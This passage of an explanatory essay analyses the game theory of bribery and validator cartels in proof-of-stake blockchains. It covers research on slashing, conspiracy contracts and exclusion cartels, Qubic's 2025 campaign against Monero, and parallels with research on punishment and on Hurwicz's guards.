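If honest proposers keep including the penalty anyway, the briber has to keep paying validators to refuse it. At 5 cents a vote, $100 pays for 34 refusals per block for fewer than 60 blocks, or about twelve minutes at Ethereum's pace. The contract can make bribery harder by accepting proof for a week after an agent asks for its deposit back. Spread over a week of blocks, $100 comes to less than a hundredth of a cent per vote.

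A large network is also harder to bribe than a small one. If Ethereum has 500,000 validators, a third of them together earn about 2.3 ether, or roughly $8,700, for each 6.4-minute round of voting. One agent with a $100 deposit couldn't pay for even one round.

But a validator who refuses a block loses the same reward whether the block carries one penalty or a thousand. A thousand cheats with deposits of $100 each could together offer $100,000, enough to replace the lost rewards for eleven rounds. Ethereum's inactivity leak would begin before the eleven rounds ended and make refusing more expensive. In the smaller example, twenty cheats who each face a loss of 100 could offer 2,000, which raises the bribe from 0.29 to 5.88 per validator per block.

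The cheats would have a free-rider problem of their own. If the validators agreed to refuse every penalty from the contract, a cheat who had paid nothing would be as safe as one who had paid. The validators could solve this by keeping a list of the cheats who had paid and protecting only them.

### Buying a different history

Some bribers want to change the ledger itself. For example, someone who has paid for goods with digital money might bribe validators to replace the block that records the payment, then spend the same money again, which is called double-spending.

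*Why Buy When You Can Rent?* (Bonneau, 2016) gave the first peer-reviewed account of bribery attacks on blockchains. *Smart Contracts and Bribes* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) summarized a design by McCorry, Hicks and Meiklejohn in which the briber and the miner don't have to trust each other. A smart contract holds the bribe and releases it when given proof that the miner has done what the briber wanted.

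Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that replacing one recent block on Ethereum would cost less than 0.09 ether (about $334) in bribes and wouldn't require any validator to commit a slashable offence. The briber may have to buy thousands of votes, but each one costs only slightly more than the few cents a validator earns for voting. The researchers assume that the briber happens to propose the next two blocks and that enough validators accept any profitable offer.

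Lasting control costs far more. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues consider a staking organization with 23.9 per cent of the stake that wants 33 per cent. It could pay about 318,000 other validators to leave the network, but each would want about 9.23 ether to make up for years of lost rewards. That comes to roughly 2.9 million ether, or more than $10 billion. Ethereum's large stake therefore protects much better against a permanent takeover than against a bribe that has to work for only a minute.

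### Paying for obedience or for success

The briber also has to decide when to pay. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) compares guided bribing, which pays anyone who obeys, with effective bribing, which pays only if the attack succeeds. All the validators in its model care only about money. The bribed validators vote for two conflicting blocks, and the attack succeeds when those taking part hold a third of the stake. The price of the blockchain's token then falls.

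Suppose each of the hundred validators owns tokens worth 1,000, a successful attack would halve their value, and the briber offers each validator 5. The table shows what one validator gains or loses, depending on how many of the others accept.

| Other validators who accept | Refuse | Accept a bribe for obeying | Accept a bribe for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 32 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| 33 | 0 | −495 | −495 |
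| 34 to 99 | −500 | −495 | −495 |

When the briber pays for obedience, universal honesty is not an equilibrium, because a single validator can take the 5 without doing any harm if everyone else is honest. There are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, exactly 33 validators accept and the attack fails, because the next to accept would trigger the fall in price and lose 495. In the other, all 100 accept, because no validator can stop the attack alone and the 5 is partial compensation. The briber then spends 500, and the validators lose 50,000.

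When the briber pays only for success, it is an equilibrium for all validators to stay honest and also for all of them to accept the bribe. The honest equilibrium isn't very secure, because a validator loses nothing by accepting until 33 others have accepted, but no validator has a reason to go first either. A briber who pays for obedience regardless of success can get validators to join, but may spend 165 on 33 of them and still fail.

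The seventh agent has an easier task than this briber. One missing penalty of 100 would hardly affect the market, and Karakostas and colleagues note that censorship may leave a token's price unchanged. Without the loss of 500, a validator that accepts the bribe gives up only its reward for voting.

### Why a worse attack can need smaller bribes

Suppose each validator also has a deposit worth 200, which the protocol confiscates if the validator votes for conflicting blocks. A validator who takes the bribe of 5 while the others are honest ends up 195 worse off. Karakostas and colleagues prove that, if no validator alone holds a third of the stake, honesty is an equilibrium exactly when no validator's bribe is worth more than its deposit.

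Dilution works similarly but doesn't need a deposit. The protocol regularly issues new tokens to validators and gives none to offenders, so an offender's share of the total shrinks. Issuing tokens reduces the value of those held by people who aren't validators, whereas a deposit ties up the validators' own money.

Neither method rules out the equilibrium in which everyone accepts the bribe. The briber pays in dollars, but the deposit is in the blockchain's own token, which loses value when the attack succeeds. A validator who expects the attack to succeed anyway would save only the deposit's reduced value by refusing.

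| Fall in the token's price | Value of each deposit after the attack | Total bribes that keep all 100 validators obedient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 100% | 0 | Almost nothing |

The more an attack lowers the token's price, the less it costs to keep validators taking part. Slashing doesn't deter validators who already expect the attack to succeed and make the token worthless.

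Getting validators to expect this is harder. If they all start out honest, the briber has to offer more than 200 to each of 34 validators, or more than 6,800 in total. Karakostas and colleagues calculate that the equivalent for real networks is a third of all deposits. In January 2024 this was about $21.5 billion for Ethereum and $30 million for Polkadot, a smaller blockchain. These figures apply only to offences that leave proof, so they don't cover censorship.

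### When the penalty is a certainty

Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) make a stronger case for slashing in *STAKESURE*. All three work at EigenLabs, a blockchain company. In their model, a validator has a stake S and earns R for following the protocol. A briber pays the validator B₁ if an attack fails and B₂ if it succeeds. They assume that, without slashing, a successful attack makes the token worthless.

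| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No slashing, validator refuses | S + R | 0 |
| No slashing, validator accepts | S + B₁ | B₂ |
| Slashing, validator refuses | S + R | S |
| Slashing, validator accepts | B₁ | B₂ |

(The paper prints S + B₁ for a validator who accepts when there is slashing and the attack fails. Its text says that this validator loses S, so the entry here is B₁.)

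Without slashing, a briber can set B₁ slightly above R and B₂ slightly above zero. Each validator then does better by accepting whether or not the attack succeeds, so they all accept, the attack succeeds, and the briber pays each of them only B₂. With slashing, validators who take part in a successful attack lose S, and Deb and colleagues put the cost of corrupting the network at a third of the total stake. If each of the hundred validators has a stake of 1,000, corrupting 34 of them costs 34,000.

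This result relies on two entries in the last column. An honest validator keeps S after a successful attack only if the token survives. If the price falls to zero, S is worth nothing and the column is the same as it was without slashing. A fall to zero is the extreme case in the model by Karakostas and colleagues, so the two papers differ mainly on what happens to the price.

The other entry assumes that the penalty is carried out. Deb and colleagues expect users to agree on which version of the ledger to keep, and the offenders to lose their stakes on that version. If validators think they have only a 10 per cent chance of losing their stakes, a bribe of slightly more than 100 outweighs the expected loss from a stake of 1,000. The cost of corrupting 34 validators then falls from 34,000 to about 3,400. The same calculation determined whether the seventh agent would cheat.

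Deb and colleagues also estimate what a briber could gain. In June 2023 Ethereum carried about $410 billion in assets and had only $33 billion in stake, but they argue that validators can't simply take the assets, because every computer that checks the blocks would reject an invalid transfer. A briber could instead profit from payments that lead to something irreversible elsewhere, such as an exchange handing over dollars. An exchange can protect itself by waiting until a rival version of the ledger could no longer confuse anyone.

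None of this covers the seventh agent's bribe. Deb and colleagues classify censorship as a fault that people have to resolve by discussion rather than by software.

### A contract that punishes the honest

A briber also has to worry about validators who promise to help and then don't. Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion*, model a contract that deals with them and runs on a second blockchain that the validators under attack don't control.

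The briber locks up the money for the bribes in a smart contract, and each validator who joins locks up a deposit. The contract requires validators to keep following the protocol until those who have joined hold enough voting power, which in this model is at least half of the total. If they don't reach that threshold by a deadline, everyone gets their deposit back. Once they reach it, the contract requires them to attack. Validators who comply receive their deposit and a share of the bribe if the attack succeeds, and the contract burns the deposit of anyone who doesn't.

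Joining therefore carries no risk in the model, because a validator earns its usual income if the attack never starts and more if it does. Zhang and colleagues prove that once everyone has joined, a validator that leaves while the others stay earns strictly less.

The deposit has to be large enough that disobeying never pays. For every validator, the condition is

D > Rₘ + max(|R_d|, |R_d′|).

Here D is the deposit and Rₘ is what the validator earns from a successful attack. R_d is what it earns by attacking while most validators stay honest, and R_d′ is what it earns by staying honest while the attack succeeds. The bars mean absolute value, so a loss of 50 counts as 50.

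Suppose a successful attack earns a validator 8, attacking alone costs it 50 in slashed stake, and staying honest during a successful attack earns it nothing. Disobeying could then improve the validator's position by at most 58, the difference between its best outcome (gaining 8) and its worst (losing 50). The deposit has to exceed that, so 60 is enough. The briber can ask for much more, because validators who intend to obey expect to get their deposits back.

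On Ethereum, the conspirators would still commit a slashable offence by voting for conflicting blocks. The contract in the paper therefore returns a deposit only if its owner has never voted for a block containing proof against another conspirator. As long as the conspirators control enough votes, the proof never reaches the ledger and nobody loses stake.

Conspirators ordinarily face the same problem as the paying passengers on the tram. If one breaks the agreement, each of the others would rather somebody else dealt with it. The contract burns the defector's deposit at no cost to the others, so nobody can free-ride on the punishing. Zhang and colleagues don't mention the research on punishment, but programmable enforcement helps the conspirators as much as it helped the ten agents. Boyd and Richerson found that punishment can sustain almost any rule, and here it sustains one that forbids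 validators to punish cheats.

A similar contract could keep the seventh agent from paying 33 validators and then failing to find a 34th. The agent would owe nothing until 34 had joined, and each would lose a deposit if it voted for the penalty. The threshold in the model is higher than 34 because the conspirators have to build a new version of the ledger rather than just block one transaction.

### How safe is the conspirators' money?

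Zhang and colleagues assume that the second blockchain is secure and doesn't depend on its validators' self-interest. Otherwise the same kind of bribery could defeat the conspirators' contract. For example, a conspirator about to lose a deposit of 60 could offer the second blockchain's validators up to 60 to leave out the penalty, as the seventh agent does on the first.

One suggestion is to run the conspirators' contract on a separate blockchain where more than two-thirds of the validators are honest. But if honest validators are common enough there to protect the contract, they may also be common enough on the blockchain under attack to refuse the bribe. The attack works best when the validators it targets are purely selfish and the validators running the contract are mostly honest.

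The contract also needs a perfect source of information about the first blockchain. The source has to report how each validator voted, even while two versions of the ledger compete, and whether anyone voted for a block containing proof against a conspirator. Zhang and colleagues suggest the source could run on tamper-resistant hardware. Any mistake would burn an obedient validator's deposit or return a defector's, so conspirators who doubted the source would have less reason to lock up money.

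Soóki-Tóth and colleagues agree that bribing across two blockchains is awkward, partly because of delays between them, but they show that a second blockchain may not be necessary. Upgrades in 2024 and 2025 made it much cheaper for a contract on Ethereum to check what Ethereum's own validators have done. This may be enough for a bribe to replace one block. A larger attack faces another difficulty, because the conspirators would be keeping their deposits on the ledger they were trying to damage, and honest validators could leave out the payments.

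Zhang and colleagues knew of no major cryptocurrency that had suffered such an attack. They suggest that the attack may be hard to organize, that validators may fear the token's price would fall, or that some validators refuse on principle. Fear of a price fall is the least convincing explanation for small validators, who lose the same amount whether or not they join. It should matter more to a validator with over a third of the stake, because its decision alone could determine whether the price falls.

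### Did Qubic bribe Monero's miners?

In 2025, the blockchain Qubic made the best-documented recent attempt to buy control of another blockchain with outside money. Its target was Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy. Monero's miners compete to add blocks by using computing power, so they have no stake that anyone could slash. Qubic, which has its own token, offered them better pay for mining Monero through its pool, a service that coordinates many miners' computers.

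Qubic sold the Monero the pool earned. According to Rekt's *Hashrate Heist or Hype?*, it used half the proceeds to buy and destroy its own tokens, which tends to support their price, and gave the other half to miners as bonuses. Cryptonewz's *Monero’s 51% Attack Problem* (2025) reports Qubic's claim that mining through the pool was, at its peak, nearly three times as lucrative as ordinary Monero mining. Qubic's share of Monero's computing power grew over several months from under 2 per cent to more than 27 per cent.

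Outbidding Monero for its miners was fairly cheap. Ved estimates in *Monero's Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* that Monero's miners together receive about $120,000 a day in new coins. Offering half of them a 10 per cent raise would cost a rival only about $6,000 a day on top of the value of the coins they mined.

On 12 August 2025 Qubic announced that it had more than 51 per cent of Monero's computing power. A rival chain had just replaced six blocks of Monero's ledger in a reorganization. The Defiant reported that analysts at BitMEX Research saw no evidence of double-spending and doubted that Qubic had a majority.

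Later measurements support the doubts. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks with the help of keys that Qubic had published. Its share averaged 23.4 per cent over the whole period. It passed 50 per cent in some hours but never reached 51 per cent over a full day.

Qubic did use its power against other miners. Lee and Kim found ten periods with signs of selfish mining, in which a miner keeps new blocks secret and releases them later so that the network discards other miners' blocks. Over these periods and the gaps that followed them, the network accepted 11,045 of Qubic's blocks, 4 per cent fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

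Qubic may have hoped to profit by damaging a competitor, which researchers call a Goldfinger attack, or it may have wanted publicity. Lee and Kim found no lasting effect on Monero's price, which fell 1 per cent between 1 August and 17 October, while Qubic's token lost 43 per cent. Monero's computing power grew from about 5.5 billion calculations per second in August 2025 to 7.17 billion in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026). This makes a majority slightly harder to buy.

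Qubic's payments to miners were closer to rent than to bribes in the sense that Karakostas and colleagues use. Qubic paid for computing power and didn't require any miner to break a rule. The pool decided which blocks to hold back, and miners would have done the same work for the same bonus if the pool had released every block at once. Unlike the 34 validators, the miners also weren't letting off an offender, since there was no penalty for them to block.

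The case shows that money from outside a blockchain can quickly change who controls it, even if the buyer gains little, but not whether validators with stakes to lose would accept a bribe to break the rules. The clearest agreement to break them came from Qubic's own validators. Rekt reports that they voted to discard other miners' Monero blocks once Qubic had a majority.

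## How validators can form a cartel without a briber

Qubic's validators agreed to discard other miners' blocks by voting on it, and a vote like that lets each validator see how many others are willing before any of them acts. On a blockchain with slashing, learning this is supposed to be the hard part of forming a cartel. Suppose one of the hundred validators wants to help finalize two conflicting blocks so that it can spend the same money twice. Without slashing, it could sign both blocks, wait to see who followed, and lose nothing if too few did. With slashing, its two signatures prove an offence, so it would have to expose itself to punishment before learning whether others would join.

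Chung and Liu-Zhang show that validators can learn this without risk if they declare their willingness first. Their paper presents the attack as an idealized game rather than a working design.

### Declaring first and attacking later

Each validator in the game is either honest, meaning it always follows the protocol, or rational, meaning it does whatever earns it the most. No validator knows another's type. Before a deadline, any validator can register with a smart contract by signing a statement that it is willing to attack. Signing commits the validator to nothing, and it is not a slashable offence because the statement isn't a vote for a block.

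After the deadline, the contract adds up the voting weight of everyone who registered and compares it with the monopoly threshold. If the total is too low, the contract cancels the attack and the validators carry on as before. If the total is high enough, the registered validators sign both blocks. This creates the first evidence against them, but by then they control which evidence enters the ledger, so they keep out every penalty against one another and withdraw their stakes.

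The monopoly threshold is the smallest voting weight that guarantees any coalition the power both to finalize two conflicting blocks and to decide which transactions enter finalized blocks. The coalition uses only ordinary actions such as proposing blocks, voting and declining to vote.

In the example, the threshold is 67 validators. They can finalize any block without the other 33, who can't finalize a penalty without them. If late messages split 66 honest validators evenly between two conflicting blocks, the other 34 can finalize both by voting for each, which brings each block to 67 votes. But those 34 can't be sure of finalizing the withdrawal of their own stakes afterwards.

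### Why any gain is enough

Chung and Liu-Zhang define the payoff of validator i as

uᵢ = ε × A − sᵢ × L.

Here ε is what each member gains from a successful attack, and sᵢ is the validator's stake. A is 1 if the validator has joined an attack that succeeds, and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the validator is slashed or can't withdraw its stake after a successful attack, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each stake is 1,000 and ε is 1. If everyone who registers goes through with the plan, a validator's payoff depends on how many others register.

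| Other validators who register | Stay honest | Register |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 66 to 99 | 0 | +1 |

Registering is never worse than staying honest and is sometimes better. Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that registering and following the plan is an equilibrium for all rational validators, whatever the mixture of types, and that none would regret its choice even if it later learned everyone's type.

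The size of the stake makes no difference, because nobody signs conflicting blocks until the cartel can prevent the penalties. A gain of 1 would be enough even if each stake were a million. Deb and colleagues estimated that corrupting 34 validators would cost 34,000, but they assumed that the offenders would lose their stakes.

Unlike the contracts that pay bribes, this one "reveals willingness that is already there." The cartel still needs 67 willing validators, so it can't form if at least 34 of the hundred are honest. Nobody registering is also an equilibrium, because a validator gains nothing by registering if nobody else does.

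### Deposits against informers

A protocol could try to break up the cartel by rewarding anyone who reports a double vote. Chung and Liu-Zhang counter this with a second deposit, separate from the stake, which each member locks in the cartel's contract. If any member is slashed, the contract burns all the deposits. Otherwise, it returns them once every member has withdrawn its stake.

Members have no reason to inform if each deposit is at least as large as everything its owner could earn by reporting all the others:

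Dᵢ ≥ the sum of bⱼ over every validator j other than i,

where bⱼ is the reward for reporting validator j. If each report pays 10, a deposit of 990 is enough among a hundred validators. An informer could then collect at most 990 and would lose at least as much.

The deposits also discourage free-riding inside the cartel. In the basic version, a validator that registers and leaves the double voting to others still receives ε if the attack succeeds. With deposits, members get their money back only if they sign both blocks.

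Locking up money costs nothing in the model, which is a strong assumption for a large network. With 500,000 validators and Ethereum's reward of about 0.0078 ether per report, the formula requires each member to deposit about 3,900 ether, though their stake might be only 32 ether. A smaller deposit might work in practice, since one informer is unlikely to collect every reward. But generous rewards would at least make a cartel expensive to organize.

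A protocol could also punish validators for registering, so Chung and Liu-Zhang let them register through anonymous accounts. Nobody can then tell which validator owns which account, so a protocol that never accepts evidence against an honest validator can't slash anyone for registering.

Because members are anonymous, one validator could open several accounts to make the cartel look large enough. The contract therefore returns only one deposit per validator, which makes registering twice unprofitable when each deposit is at least 2ε. Members lose their anonymity when they attack, because they sign the conflicting blocks with their own keys and must reveal their accounts to recover their deposits.

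### What the model leaves out

Chung and Liu-Zhang don't include a fall in the token's price. Suppose a successful attack lowers the price by 1 per cent. Every validator then loses 10 on its stake of 1,000, whether or not it took part.

| Other validators who register | Stay honest | Register |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 66 | 0 | −9 |
| 67 to 99 | −10 | −9 |

The 67th validator to register triggers the attack and loses 9 as a result. As in the bribery game with a falling price, all hundred validators registering is still an equilibrium, although each ends up 9 worse off than if nobody had registered. Registering is also no longer the best choice for every mixture of types, so a validator has to guess how many others are willing to register.

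The model also leaves out enforcement by courts or by users who switch to a version of the ledger on which the attackers have lost their stakes. Transactions have no fees, and the members' gain is assumed, so the model doesn't cover how 67 validators would share the proceeds of spending the same money twice.

Chung and Liu-Zhang also assume that blocks keep arriving on time until every member has withdrawn. The longer a network makes departing validators wait, the longer the cartel has to hold together. In the basic version, registrations are public, so an exchange that saw 67 validators sign up could stop accepting payments before the attack began.

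Finally, honest validators never register, even to set a trap. If 60 willing validators registered along with seven who were only pretending, the contract would start an attack that the 60 couldn't finish. The 60 would have signed evidence against themselves. They could still block the penalties, but couldn't withdraw their stakes unless others voted with them.

### Punishers who count heads first

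Declaring first also helps people who want to punish defectors. In the 2010 model by Boyd and colleagues, the members of a group of 18 first signal whether they are willing to punish. Those who signal willingness contribute and punish defectors only if enough others have signalled it too. Otherwise they defect like everyone else and lose only the payoff they gave up to signal.

Punishers also lose less as more people join in, because a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to retaliate. If someone punishing a defector alone loses k, each of n punishers loses k/n². Four punishers therefore lose k/16 each, or k/4 in total.

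Punishers do best in groups with exactly enough of them to sustain punishment. If one punisher in such a group stopped, the rest would stop too, and cooperation would collapse. This keeps second-order free-riders, who contribute when they see enough signals but never punish, from taking over. They can replace the defectors but not the punishers they depend on.

When a contribution produces four times its own value and group members are slightly related, punishers can spread even from very small numbers, as long as each needs no more than three others to join in punishing. In a group of 18, four punishers secure about two-thirds of the gains that requiring more punishers would bring.

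But coordinated punishment doesn't always leave people better off. In *Coordinated and uncoordinated punishment in a team investment game* (Calabuig, Jiménez-Jiménez and Olcina, 2024), two investors could punish a third player who decided how much of their investment to return. Coordination raised both investments and returns, but the investors punished so often that the extra gains disappeared.

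Chung and Liu-Zhang don't cite this research, so the comparison is an inference. Punishers and cartel members both declare themselves, count their numbers, and act only if there are enough of them. Counting makes punishment practical because no punisher has to confront a defector alone, and it lets cartel members escape punishment because none of them has to break the rules alone.

In Boyd and colleagues' model, signalling lowers the signaller's payoff enough that no one gains by signalling and then leaving the punishing to others. Registering for the basic cartel, by contrast, is free, so insincere registrations could be a problem. Requiring a deposit would penalize insincere members, but sincere members would get it back, whereas punishers in the model never recover what they lose by signalling.

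McCabe (2014), in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, extended the analysis by letting defectors also coordinate to punish cooperators. Coordinated punishers could spread among defectors who didn't punish, but not among those who punished cooperators together.

### Shutting out those who stay honest

People sometimes punish those who contribute, which researchers call antisocial punishment. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much, sometimes enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

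*Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) describes a validator cartel whose members ignore everyone outside it and share all the rewards, as a majority of miners could on Bitcoin. The members don't have to sign conflicting blocks, so they need not commit either of Ethereum's slashable offences.

One validator starts the cartel by posting a contract, and others reply by stating their voting weight. The contract admits them in random order until the members together have enough weight to run the blockchain alone. It must also exclude few enough validators that those left out blame slow connections. If it excluded too many, they would notice the attack and the token's price would fall.

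A validator with a share v of the voting weight normally earns a share v of the rewards. In a cartel with total weight V, it earns a share v/V. Suppose a hundred equal validators share rewards of 100, and 67 of them form a cartel without attracting attention. Each member then earns 1.49 instead of 1, and the other 33 earn nothing.

The validator that posts the contract is guaranteed a place in the cartel. If all the others apply, each has a two-thirds chance of getting in and can expect to earn 0.995, slightly less than before. But if just one of them refuses, the cartel forms without it and it earns nothing. Yeo and Zhang prove that it is an equilibrium for validators to start the cartel, apply to join and state their true weight. They call the result a tragedy of the commons.

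A validator also has no reason to lie about its weight. If it understates its weight, the contract may admit extra members, who take a share of the rewards. If it overstates its weight, the cartel may start without enough real weight and fail.

Yeo and Zhang suggest paying smaller block rewards when fewer validators take part. In the example, the cartel would become unprofitable if the total reward with 67 participants were less than 67 per cent of the full reward. But the cartel could switch to software without this rule.

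In laboratory experiments and most models, people who punish contributors give up some of their own payoff to do so, and others can free-ride by leaving the punishing to them. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, placed players on a grid where each interacts only with neighbours. When punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by a fairly large amount, defectors who left the punishing to others formed a protective layer around clusters of punishing cooperators, who could then take over the whole grid.

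Honest validators can't count on such a layer, because the cartel's members collect the rewards that excluded validators lose, so no member gains by leaving the exclusion to someone else. Profit can also undermine well-meant punishment. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders were paid to punish, their targets contributed less to others. They argue that the payment obscures the punisher's motives and the norm that the punishment is meant to uphold.

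Visibility may protect honest validators better. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) modelled players who could pay into a fund that fined defectors or one that fined contributors. Allowing the fund against contributors reduced cooperation by about six percentage points when players couldn't see which funds existed. When they could, a minority who paid into the fund against defectors kept cooperation stable. Visibility would help honest validators for a different reason, since the exclusion cartel profits only until its victims notice it.

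### When large validators lose by joining

The need to stay unnoticed may also make the cartel unattractive to large validators. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) studies networks with a few large validators and many small ones. A cartel that has to admit most validators excludes mainly small ones, which leaves few extra rewards for its members, but a large validator that is left out loses a lot.

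Suppose two large validators have 20 votes each and 60 small ones have one vote each. The cartel needs 67 votes and can leave out at most 12 of the 62 validators without being noticed. If everyone applies and the order is random, the large validators' prospects are as follows.

| Large validators among the first 50 admitted | Chance | Their joint share of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 65% | 45.5% |
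| One | 32% | 29.0% |
| Neither | 3% | 27.3% on average |

(In the last case, the contract has to keep admitting validators until one of the large ones arrives.) Together, the two large validators can expect 39.6 per cent of the rewards, less than the 40 per cent they earn by being honest. The small validators have only 60 votes, so they can't form the cartel without a large one.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea in simulations using real stakes from Ethereum and Solana, assuming that a cartel needs half the voting weight. They grouped Ethereum's roughly one million validators by operator, which left 10,040. The largest, Lido, held 22.3 per cent of the stake, and Binance held 8.3 per cent. Once the cartel had to include more than 5,781 members, large validators as a group earned less than they would have by acting honestly. On Solana, where the largest of 1,397 validators held 3.2 per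 cent, the threshold was 425 members.

The simulations cover cases that the paper's proof does not. For Ethereum, the proof guarantees a loss only when the cartel has at least 7,232 members. The proof doesn't apply to Solana, which would need 224,137 validators to meet the proof's conditions. On both networks, the loss disappears again as the cartel approaches full membership, because nobody is left to exclude.

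Jiang and colleagues conclude that large validators would stay out, and that some concentration of power might therefore prevent this kind of censorship. But they measure the large validators' combined earnings, even though each validator decides alone. If all the small validators in the example apply, one large validator's expected share of the rewards depends on whether the other one applies.

| | The other applies | The other refuses |
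|---|---|---|
| Apply | 19.8% | 28.6% |
| Refuse | 0% | 20% |

Each large validator does better by applying, whatever the other does, even though both would earn slightly more if both refused. This joint loss protects the network only if the large validators can trust each other to stay out. Jiang and colleagues also point out that large validators might influence the order of admission and put themselves first.

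### Why such cartels are rarely seen

Yeo and Zhang write that nobody has yet observed an exclusion cartel in practice. Slashing records do little to explain why. According to Chung and Liu-Zhang, operators' mistakes often cause slashing, such as running the same validator key on two machines. This shows that slashing catches careless operators, but not that it has deterred attackers. A cartel above the monopoly threshold would keep its penalties off the record, and an exclusion cartel need not commit a slashable offence.

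An attack that finalized two conflicting blocks would still be hard to miss, because anyone can verify the votes behind both. Exclusion is easier to hide, and Yeo and Zhang think the most likely explanation is that small cartels exist but go unnoticed. This is hard to rule out, but such cartels can't be very profitable, because excluding three of a hundred equal validators raises the others' rewards by only about 3 per cent.

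Fear of a fall in the token's price could deter a larger cartel. Suppose validators earn 3 per cent a year on their stakes. A cartel with 67 per cent of the voting weight would raise this to about 4.5 per cent, so a lasting price fall of 1.5 per cent would cancel the first year's extra income. As with bribery, the risk of a price fall matters mainly to large validators. Yeo and Zhang add that an attacker can bet against the token in outside markets and profit from its fall.

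Reputation is a better explanation on Ethereum than on Solana. In the figures Jiang and colleagues use, the ten largest operators hold about 55 per cent of Ethereum's stake, so no cartel could reach two-thirds without at least one of them. The ten include the exchanges Binance, Coinbase and Kraken, which have customers to lose and could be found by a court. On Solana, the ten largest validators hold only about 23 per cent, and two of them are anonymous.

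Anonymity may not protect colluding validators for long. Yeo and Zhang cite research showing that observers can often identify Bitcoin users from network traffic. How much the law deters validators is harder to judge, because there is no case to study when the threat of prosecution works.

Many validators may follow the rules out of habit. Yeo and Zhang compare them with bidders in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them, but people in experiments don't always do this. If even a few validators misstated their voting weight, others might not trust the cartel enough to join.

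Habit needs to hold only among a minority. If 34 of the hundred validators keep running the standard software without considering the alternatives, neither cartel can reach 67. This makes habit the least demanding explanation, but validators may abandon it once deviating becomes easy and clearly profitable. Habit didn't stop some of Bittensor's validators from copying scores, or many of Monero's miners from moving to Qubic's pool.

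## Who acts when validators fail

Once 67 of the 100 validators form a cartel, the protocol can't punish them, because every penalty needs their votes. Somebody outside the protocol has to act instead, but that person may be lazy or corrupt too, and if every overseer needs another, no finite number of overseers is enough.

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) contrasts Juvenal's distrust of guards with Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz sides with neither. The supply of guards is finite, yet people follow many rules most of the time, so the chain of guards watching guards must often end.

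### Guards who watch each other

Some punishments need no guard. Hurwicz mentions car parks with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. A smart contract can also punish automatically, but only while validators run it.

Where guards are necessary, the chain can end with people Hurwicz calls intervenors. They refuse on principle to act corruptly, and they have enough power or respect to discourage corruption in others. Hurwicz thinks such people exist, though they may be rare.

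The chain can also end with selfish people who gain by exposing corruption. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation, a secret test much like Rahman's planted errors, which led to arrests. These officials were not elected, but the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Voters can also end the chain by removing supervisors who tolerate corruption.

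A few guards can watch one another in a circle. With three, the first protects the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Hurwicz says this works if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest, but the three could agree to steal the treasure together. Suppose it is worth 90 and a guard who informs on the others earns 20. Three thieves would get 30 each, so none would inform, but nine would get only 10 each, so any of them would gain by informing. A larger circle is therefore harder to corrupt, unless its members lock up deposits that they lose if they inform, as in Chung and Liu-Zhang's cartel.

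Hurwicz also rejects the common claim that an equilibrium enforces itself because nobody gains by changing their own move. The claim covers only legal moves, and a player may still gain from an illegal one. Similarly, a proof that validators do best by following the protocol gives little assurance that they will follow it if the proof leaves out moves such as joining a bribery contract on another blockchain.

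### Rules that hold because people expect them to

Hurwicz's strictest test of enforcement requires every illegal move to be worse than some legal one, whatever other people do. He concedes that this is too strict, since even law-abiding people may break a rule when everyone else does. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, proposes a weaker test, in which obeying only has to be each person's best choice when they expect everyone else to obey.

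Many different rules can pass this test. Suppose a validator earns 1 when it votes with the quorum and nothing otherwise. It then does best to accept blocks that contain valid penalties if it expects the others to accept them, and to reject those blocks if it expects the others to reject them. Myerson makes the same point about constitutions. Anyone could write a rival constitution, but people keep to the old one because they expect others to keep to it and to punish those who don't.

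Ending the chain of punishers this way requires no final enforcer, and it adds no expense as long as validators expect each other to follow the rules. But that expectation can change quickly. The contract in which cartel members register works by showing validators that enough others are ready to break the rules.

A constitution also needs officials with a reason to enforce it. Myerson starts from a 1974 model by Gary Becker and George Stigler, in which an official's future rewards must be worth at least the gain from abusing power divided by the chance of discovery. If the gain is 20 and the chance is 0.2, the rewards must be worth at least 100. The same calculation applied to the seventh agent's deposit. Officials can pay for these rewards themselves by posting a bond that is returned when they retire, much as validators get back their stakes.

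The bond creates a new temptation for the leader to convict innocent officials and resell their jobs. Myerson's answer is that the leader has to try officials in front of the other officials, so that they guard one another. If the leader cheats one of them, the rest stop trusting the leader's promises and begin to abuse their own power or rebel.

That requires a group small enough to hear every case and close enough that its members trust one another's judgement. Such a group protects its own privileges first, which is a drawback if validators form one. Neither economist discusses blockchains, but the members of an exclusion cartel could also trust each other while shutting everyone else out.

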